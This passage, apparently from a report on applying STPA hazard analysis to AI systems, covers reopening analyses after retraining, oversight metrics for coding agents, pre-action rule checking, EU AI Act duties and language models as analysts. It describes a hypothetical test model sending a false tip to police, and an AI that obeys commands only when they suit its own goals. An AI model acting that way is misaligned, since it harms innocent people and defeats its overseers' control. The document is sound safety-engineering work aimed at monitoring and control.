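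### Changes that should reopen the analysis

PHASE adds a class of loss scenarios in which a model's behaviour changes faster than the safeguards around it. The change may come from retraining, an update or wider use. Such scenarios can also arise outside AI, although Rismani and colleagues call them unique to it. TCAS's designers assumed a maximum density of air traffic for the next 20 years, and growing traffic could have outpaced their design in much the same way. But retraining can change an AI system's behaviour everywhere at once while the control structure looks the same.

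This causes a problem for PHASE's advice to update the analysis especially when the control structure changes. A hospital that installed a retrained alert would have the same boxes and arrows as before. It would do better to use what Leveson calls *signposts*, changes that the designers foresee and for which they plan a response. Four kinds of event should at least reopen the analysis of an AI system:

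| Event | Example | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developers retrain the sepsis alert on records from wards that already use it | Step 4, with the assumptions about the data and the model |
| Model replacement | A company puts a new model behind its coding agent | Step 3, because the new model may be able to take actions the old one could not |
| New use | A school uses the storyboard model to illustrate textbooks | Step 1, with new stakeholders and losses |
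| Change in who must obey | The hospital requires physicians to act on the alert | Step 2, because the alarm becomes a control action |

Analysts would also have to redo the steps that follow the starting point. Even routine maintenance, such as retraining, deserves attention. If an early alarm leads a physician to give antibiotics before taking a blood culture, the culture may come back negative, and the record may then label the infant as healthy. A model trained on such records could learn not to raise an alarm for infants like those the old model had helped.

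Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of coding agents includes a constraint that companies can use when replacing a model. If the model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards can handle, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. A company could apply this by testing the new model against the existing monitors before making the replacement.

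The rule for retraining would require developers to reopen the analysis every day for an agent that learns continuously. They can instead agree in advance how far the agent's policy may change, and reopen the analysis only if the policy goes beyond that limit. The EU's AI Act treats learning systems in a similar way. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

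### Operating metrics for a coding agent

A company's safety document can show that a control exists, but not whether it still works a year later. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies regularly report figures on how they oversee their coding agents:

- the share of agent activity that the monitoring covers, and the time from an alert to an intervention
- the number of code changes that agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle, and the quality of a sample of reviews
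- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and to the limits of sandboxes

Suppose a company's reviewers can carefully read 200 changes a day, and its AI agents go from making 150 changes a day to 600. The company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change, as its written policy requires, but each change now gets only a third of the attention it needs. Comparing the number of changes with the reviewers' capacity would show this shortfall.

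Some of these figures could help an attacker, for instance by showing which activity nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish aggregate or redacted figures in safety reports and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. They say that current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose this kind of operating data.

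The proposal specifies indicators but no thresholds or responses, so a company could report slower interventions every quarter and do nothing about them. Aggregate figures can also hide the worst case. If 999 alerts led to action within four minutes and one took two months, the median would be no more than four minutes. The public tier should therefore include the longest delay as well as a typical one.

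### A false tip to the police

Suppose a company tests a model with access to the live internet, and the model submits a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip ends up in a spam folder, and the company takes two months to notice it and tell the police.

The company might say that the tip did no harm, while the police might object to the delay. An analyst applying STPA's worst-case rule would side with the police, because the company could not count on a spam filter and a more believable tip could send detectives after an innocent person.

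Two of the general loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues describe could produce such a delay. In one, the signal exists but sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches anyone who can act. In the other, the right person knows what has happened, but the organisation's procedures slow the response. Faster log searches would help only with the first. To address the second, a company could authorise one person to warn an affected organisation before the internal investigation ends.

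The police could hardly supply the missing feedback, because a false tip from a model may look like any other. A monitoring plan would state the assumption that a model under test changes nothing outside the test. The indicator would be any attempt to send information to an outside website, and the threshold would be one attempt. The company running the test should be responsible for monitoring this indicator, because it has the logs. After an attempt, the plan could require the person running the test to stop the test within minutes and warn the website's owner within a day.

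The company could also suspend live internet access for all its internal tests. In Leveson's ranking, this is better than fast detection because it removes the opportunity for the harm. But a company that tests its models only on imitation websites may learn less about how they behave on real ones.

### Checking each action before it happens

Even fast monitoring may be too slow for an agent that can act in seconds. Carlucci and colleagues found several gaps in published oversight arrangements, including a 30-minute delay in monitoring. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each action before the agent takes it.

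Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list events, change an event and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues reveals the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA to turn hazards into rules. They start with what stakeholders value and derive losses from it. Then they look for behaviour that could cause those losses, without drawing a full control structure. The calendar agent gets two rules:

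| | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The user's private information leaks | People learn too late that a meeting has moved |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change |
| Rule a program can check | No email may contain information that is private to someone other than the recipient, or anything derived from it | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change |

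A separate program would intercept every use of a tool and apply the rules. It could block an action, require one, allow one without confirmation, or prompt the user to confirm it. The program has to be separate because an agent might not follow its instructions. It also has to limit these prompts, because people stop paying attention to them when they are constant.

To apply the privacy rule, the program needs a way to identify private information. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply labels that describe what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. If a tool wrongly labels a medical appointment as public, the program will allow its details to be shared.

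The two rules can also conflict. Once the agent has read the calendar, anything it writes could draw on the private appointment. A strict program would block all emails from then on, but the second rule requires an email to every attendee. Doshi and colleagues suggest resolving this by hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

Doshi and colleagues tested the approach with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none among sequences up to a limited length, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it does not establish that they work on a real agent, because the team had not yet built the program that intercepts the agent's tool calls. They also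 limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, since precise rules are hard to write for an agent that may do anything.

A rule against sending information to outside websites during tests could immediately block a false tip like the one to the police. But the program would need labels detailed enough to distinguish reading a page from submitting a form, because an agent may use the same web browser for both. A log of blocked actions would also be a good leading indicator. If an agent's attempts to submit forms rose from one a week to 50 after a model replacement, the company would know, before any form got through, that the agent's behaviour had changed.

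### Monitoring and reporting duties in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks. Their reports give the provider the kind of feedback that was missing in several of PHASE's cases.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

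As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both start with the postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

The manufacturer of an insulin pump would have to monitor it even before 2028, because EU law on medical devices already requires monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

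A set of rows like those above could meet a provider's duty to have a monitoring plan. But the Act does not require the plan to list the assumptions behind each safeguard, so one that tracked only accuracy and complaints might also be acceptable.

The duty to report begins only after a serious incident, so it probably would not cover the false tip to the police, which caused no serious harm. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that took two months to notice a death could still report it on time. The reporting duty therefore works well only if the monitoring plan makes the provider check often enough, for example by setting a maximum time between an event and its detection.

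### Whether a list of known hazards can reveal new ones

Analysts can only write indicators for hazards they have thought of. This is a problem in practice. For example, a monitoring plan based on the seven loss scenarios in the insulin analysis would not have included a check for a changing policy.

The objection is weaker against indicators that track hazards or assumptions than against those that track particular causes. A finger-prick test detects dangerously low glucose whether the cause is a bad sensor, a changed policy or something no analyst has imagined. The nightly heart-rate comparison would also detect a change in infants' heart rates caused by a new drug, although its designers were thinking only of the monitors. Leveson adds that if a hazard occurs that the engineers thought they had prevented, they should review their whole safety process as well as repair the fault, though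 a patient may already have been harmed by then.

Limited evidence suggests that a systematic search finds warning signs that experienced staff have missed. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA called EWaSAP to look for early warnings. They identified 43 signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial does not show that any of the signs would have predicted an accident.

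Users of Active STPA look for events that do not fit the analysis, so the method can go beyond the list. Somebody still has to notice and report those events. Leveson expects only limited help from reports of adverse events, partly because people often do not report errors. People outside the organisation may have no way to report anything. The storyboard analysis lists no loss to people who appear in sexual images without their consent, so the company could watch every indicator in its plan and never hear from them. A public address for complaints would help if someone compared the complaints with the list of losses and could add to it.

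When an accident comes as a surprise, Leveson wants investigators to find out why the indicators gave no useful warning. Perhaps nobody checked an indicator, or somebody checked it and nobody acted. If there was no indicator, finding out why may reveal other omissions. For example, if analysts left out the insulin agent's learning because they were thinking of a laboratory, they should look for everything else that can be relied on in a laboratory, such as charged batteries and a sensor that stays attached.

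## How complete, repeatable and costly the analysis is

The analysis of the insulin program included all four steps but still left out how the controller learns. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a finished analysis, or to pay for one, needs to know how often such omissions occur.

People who recommend a hazard analysis method may be making any of four claims about it, and evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a team could produce a long list of hazards that are all trivial, and two teams could agree perfectly because both overlooked the same danger.

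| Claim | What a study would have to measure |
|---|---|
| The method finds more hazards than other methods | The lists that each method produces for the same system, from the same information and in the same time |
| It finds the important hazards | Whether the causes of later harm were on the list |
| It gives similar results in different hands | The overlap between lists by analysts who worked separately |
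| It reduces harm | Harm in comparable organisations with and without it |

### Counting hazards

Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to three parts of the text-to-image project, which allows a direct comparison. The lead author did all six analyses from the same interviews and workshop notes, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

| Part of the project | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
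|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the public demo | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the demo | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are identical, but comparing them means little because the two columns count different things. A failure mode belongs to a single function or step, while an unsafe control action belongs to a command. The totals also depend on where the analyst chose to stop. The FMEA of the artist's use covered three of the seven steps in making a storyboard, and the STPA of the training data covered four of the six control actions in the diagram.

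Using both FMEA and STPA, the analyst found filters that remove too much or too little, including one that discards new English words. FMEA was especially thorough on individual steps, because the analyst had to ask whether each filter might fail completely, work only partly, go too far or do something unintended. With STPA, the analyst also found faults between teams, such as filtering requirements that arrive too late to use.

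One person did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into the other. Two separate analysts might have produced lists that differed more.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA outside AI. In the winter of 2014–15, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart applied the three techniques to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it. The students rated the techniques about equally easy to understand and use. The experimenters had written a software tool for STPA, so they had some stake in the result.

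A comparison of FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision-avoidance system came out more evenly, with broadly similar results from the two methods.

The extra time beginners need probably carries over to AI, where most developers would also be beginners. The wider range of requirements is less certain to carry over. A student who analyses train doors gets a settled design and knows that nobody wants a passenger trapped, whereas an analyst on an AI project may first have to find out who prepares the data and then persuade people to agree on the losses.

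*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system in 2025, he identified causal factors that an unstructured analysis could miss. Unstructured brainstorming is a weaker alternative than FMEA, but the comparison matters in practice because many AI companies now use it.

### Finding the hazards that matter

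In the image-model comparison, Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research and news reports. Some of the problems were already well known, such as filters that let adult content through, while others seemed to be new, such as a client stating the requirements for a video too late.

Comparing the findings with the literature can show that the analyst rediscovered known problems and that other findings may be new, but not how serious any problem is. A late client, which is a nuisance to a filmmaker, counts as much in the totals as a filter that lets through abusive images.

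The FMEA captures one serious harm more clearly than the STPA. Rismani and colleagues' discussion of the FMEA of the training data links weak filtering to sexual images of people who never consented, and to damage to those people's mental health and reputation. The STPA's list of losses has no entry for the people depicted. FMEA has a column for the effect of each failure, so an analyst can record a harm whenever they think of it, whereas an STPA analyst who thinks of one late has to go back and change the list of losses.

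It's hard to do better than this in advance, because the failures haven't happened yet. Researchers could instead give analysts the design documents of a system that later hurt someone, without telling them the outcome, and check whether the cause appears on their list. The accident would have to be obscure, because few people could analyse a self-driving test car today without thinking of the Tempe crash.

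### How complete a list can be

An analyst using STPA can make sure they consider every control action against each of the method's four types of unsafe control action. The image demo has six control actions, which gives 24 combinations. A reviewer can check in a few minutes that the analyst considered them all.

A single combination can hold several unsafe control actions, because a command may be dangerous in more than one context. The four control actions that the analyst examined for the training data give only 16 combinations, but the analyst found 22 unsafe control actions among them. The table doesn't show whether there were more that the analyst missed.

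Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts for step 4 to reduce omissions when analysing systems that contain AI. Each row links a characteristic of AI to a way people could lose control. In their example, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended and its controller assumes, so it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. An analyst finds a control loop of the same general shape in the system under study, then checks whether what each row describes could happen there.

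Other prompts concern an AI that processes information much faster than the people supervising it, an organisation that has come to depend on it, and development that outpaces regulation. An engineer who thinks mainly about sensors and software could easily overlook all three.

The table covers only loops in which people control an operating process that contains an AI. It leaves out AI systems that are themselves the controller, groups of AI agents, and the layers of management above the human controller, so it wouldn't formally apply to the insulin program. But one general cause that Barrett and colleagues take from STPA is that a rule for choosing actions becomes inadequate as things change, and reading that entry might have reminded the insulin analysts of the changing policy.

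The prompts have been demonstrated on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats. Measuring how much they help would require hazard analysts to examine the same system with and without them.

Barrett and colleagues write that "there can be no guarantee with any hazard analysis technique" of finding every hazard and every pathway to loss of control. An organisation that has finished an STPA can therefore say that it considered every command in its diagram in each of the four ways, but not that it knows every way the system could hurt someone.

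### Why analysts get different results

Two competent people can follow the same four steps and produce different analyses, because much of the work is judgement. According to Rismani and colleagues, the main judgements are what counts as a loss, where to draw the system boundary, which parts are controllers, and what makes a control action unsafe.

Differences in the early steps affect the later ones. An analyst who leaves hospital management out of the diagram for the sepsis alert will never ask whether the alert became mandatory too soon, however carefully they do the later steps.

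One person's results can also change from one occasion to the next. Rismani led the analysis of the image model's training data for the 2023 comparison and again for PHASE. Both versions use the same six losses and essentially the same three hazards, so there are 18 possible links between a hazard and a loss. The two versions agree on 14 of them:

| Hazard | Losses linked only in the 2023 comparison | Losses linked only in PHASE |
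|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pairs of text and images | None | None |
| Harmful content | Quality | Diversity |
| Lack of diverse representation | Efficiency | Creativity |

Two people who filled in the links at random, with the same number of links each, would agree on nine or ten. Fourteen is better than chance, but it isn't close agreement for one analyst on one case. The changes may be second thoughts or copying slips, but either way they affect the accountability chain. Tracing a loss of creativity back through the PHASE version leads to the lack of diversity in the data, while tracing it through the 2023 version does not.

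Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts check their lists against one another. This produces a longer combined list, and the overlap gives a rough idea of how much all of them have missed.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If that analyst finds about half of all hazards, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is about 30:

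estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the analysts have found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are probably still missing. If only three hazards had appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, and about 68 would probably still be missing.

The estimate assumes that the analysts worked separately and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious, and people with the same training tend to miss the same ones. Both increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too low. For example, two engineers at an image company could produce nearly identical lists that don't mention the people in the pictures, and conclude from the formula that they had missed almost nothing.

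A team that only wants to find hazards should therefore welcome disagreement among analysts, and a nurse or a lawyer may add more to the list than another engineer would. Disagreement is a problem for a regulator. If the result depends heavily on the analyst, a company can look for a lenient one, and the regulator can learn little about which product is safer by comparing two companies' analyses. Rismani and colleagues want industry standards for good analysis, which would help the regulator more than the team.

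Rismani and colleagues improved PHASE's wording with feedback from the graduate students who tried it out, and from people at a Stanford workshop and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Such feedback is a reasonable way to make instructions clearer, but it doesn't test whether readers who follow them find the same hazards. A lecturer could easily test this in a class by giving 20 students the same description of a system, having them work alone, and comparing what they hand in.

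### Hours, skills and incentives

The STPA of the image model took 30 to 36 hours, or 10 to 12 hours for each part, not counting the time spent finding out how the system worked. The eight interviews lasted an hour each, and the artists' workshop had three 90-minute sessions. The researchers also had to recruit the participants.

A company's own staff would know much of this already. But they would probably need several people to take part, and someone who had done an STPA before. Four of the researchers had used both methods in training or in industry, though none had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

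The analysis also takes more time whenever the system changes. If a company redid all three parts every quarter at the original pace, it would spend 120 to 144 hours a year, or between three and four working weeks for one person. Updates should be faster than the first analysis, but finding out what has changed would also take time.

A few weeks of work is a small expense for a product with millions of users. The larger obstacles seem to be in how AI companies are organised. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, and most lasted an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked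 how each might apply to a system the participant had assessed.

Nearly all participants wanted more structure. Companies defined risk in different ways, and assessments often began with open-ended brainstorming. Participants liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, and that its diagram can include people as well as software. One participant liked that STPA sets out four ways a command can be unsafe, and thought the control structure would help limit the list of possible problems.

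They also foresaw trouble:

- **Incentives.** Product teams earn credit for launching features, and an analysis can delay a launch. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".
- **Unfamiliar thinking.** Many participants already knew something like FMEA. They expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams.
- **Missing knowledge.** A research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which is what step 2 requires.
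- **Unclear use.** Participants doubted that either method would work for a language or image model that customers can use for almost anything.

These are first impressions from people who had just heard of the method. They had too little time to give useful opinions on loss scenarios, the step in which an analyst looks for the causes of a bad command. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to supply much of the information and make many of the changes. Most participants worked for large multinational companies in North America, and a small company might have less bureaucracy but no staff to spare.

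Participants also praised FMEA for its structure, so the enthusiasm isn't specific to STPA. In an earlier interview study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were less hopeful and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

Participants said they would be interested in STPA if they saw concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. Companies are unlikely to produce that evidence until some have adopted the method, so the first adopters will have to start without that evidence.

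### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA is working through combinations one by one, which is tedious for people and easy to hand to a language model. In 2023, Qi and three other researchers tried this with ChatGPT on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to work alone, but thought it might outperform human experts with careful design and human help.

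In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that carries out STPA with a language model, then used STPA to look for hazards in such tools. The team includes Cody Fleming, who developed STECA.

An engineer gives the tool a short description of a system, and the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. It also writes a constraint for each unsafe control action.

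When they treated the tool as the system under analysis, the controllers included the language model, the automated checks and the engineer on call. The hazards they found would worry anyone who has to sign the final report:

- The tool keeps no record of a request to the model, so nobody can reconstruct where an entry came from.
- The model's version or the instructions governing it change between runs, so two analyses are no longer comparable.
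- The tool reports that two models disagree completely when they have only used different names for the same controller.
- Someone sends out the report while it still contains known errors.
- Someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis away from a danger.

Language models may also cite safety standards that don't exist, or write constraints too vague to test. From all this, Tetteh and colleagues derived 21 rules for writing the analysis and eight for managing the tool. They built those eight into the tool. For example, it logs every request and produces a PDF of an analysis that fails the automated checks only if the engineer records a reason.

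The 21 writing rules were tested on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or sounding too certain, and each response was scored from 0 to 2. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of requests that the model handled fully safely rose from 10 to 80 per cent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Someone building a hazard analysis tool would do better to tell the model exactly what a good safety analysis contains.

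The results on repeatability are mixed. Five models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The program makes four slots for each control action, so the difference must come mainly from the control structures, which had about 11 control actions for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models, like human analysts, already differed in step 2, when they drew up the control structures and had not yet looked for unsafe control actions.

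Each model was fairly consistent from run to run. Tetteh and colleagues ran four of the models three times on each of the three systems, and in 11 of the 12 cases the number of entries varied by no more than 12 per cent. The engineer's description affected the number more. When Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool descriptions of itself in 66, 227 and 490 words, without adding any parts, it produced 60, 48 and 80 entries.

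Agreement is difficult to measure because the result depends on how entries are matched. Matching them by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement between models by 43 to 61 percentage points. A study of human analysts would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether "late requirements" and "poor communication between teams" are one hazard or two.

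The slots also limit how many unsafe control actions the tool can find. It allows one per combination, so four control actions can yield at most 16. The human analyst found 22 for the four control actions in the image model's training data. The tool's output could therefore look complete, with every slot filled, and still list fewer than the analyst found.

Model use for all the experiments cost some tens of US dollars in total, far less than 30 hours of an engineer's time. But somebody has to check the output. Claude Sonnet 4 filled 248 slots when it analysed the tool itself. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than eight hours, not much less than the 10 to 12 hours a person needed to analyse one part of the image model from scratch. The saving may therefore be small if engineers check the output properly.

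Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, so nobody knows how they compare with a good human analysis. They measured coverage mainly with a program that searched for key phrases, whose results agreed only moderately with those of a second language model used as a judge. An early experiment suggested that a stronger set of rules helped the model identify more hazards in the tool itself. When they repeated the experiment under fixed settings, the model identified the most hazards with no rules, and they reported that the first result had failed to replicate.

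The choice of model mattered a good deal. When the tool analysed itself, a strong pair of models arrived at all eight management rules, while a weaker pair, GPT-4o and its smaller version, arrived at only three. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its low scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

For now, a language model seems most useful as one more analyst in a cross-check. The human team should write its own list first, because engineers who start with 183 plausible entries may spend their effort correcting those and never look for what is missing. Two models may also miss the same things because their training text overlaps heavily, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a nurse.

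### Whether harm falls

An analysis can reduce harm only if somebody acts on it, and the studies of AI systems did not examine whether anybody did. The 2022 interviews recorded opinions, and the comparison of FMEA and STPA counted entries on lists. Tetteh and colleagues say that they measured an improvement in the tool's output, not yet in the outcomes of using it.

History offers some indirect support. Rismani and colleagues note in the interview study that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. But those fields used many methods, most of them older than STPA, and the reductions also came with new regulations and changes in how companies worked. We therefore can't tell from this record what any one method of analysis contributed.

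Online services might be a good place to test whether hazard analysis has an effect. Google's reliability engineers use STPA to search for possible causes of outages, and outages are common enough to count. A company could analyse some of its services, leave similar ones until later, and compare the number of outages in the two groups after a year. It would have to choose the services at random, because managers who volunteer for a hazard analysis are probably careful in other ways too.

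The researchers should also expect the figures to look worse at first, because a team that has just done an STPA may add feedback and start to notice incidents that used to go unrecorded. To avoid mistaking better reporting for more harm, they would need a measure that doesn't depend on the team's vigilance, such as customer complaints or deaths in a hospital's records.

For rarer harms, it can take years to collect enough cases to tell whether a hazard analysis helped. For example, a ward might have two cases of sepsis a month and an alert that fails to flag 53 per cent of them before a physician suspects sepsis. If changes prompted by a hazard analysis cut the misses to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 230 cases with the changes and 230 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this worthwhile improvement. One ward would take nearly ten years to supply either group. Ten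 wards in each group could do it in about a year, or somewhat longer if the wards differed much.
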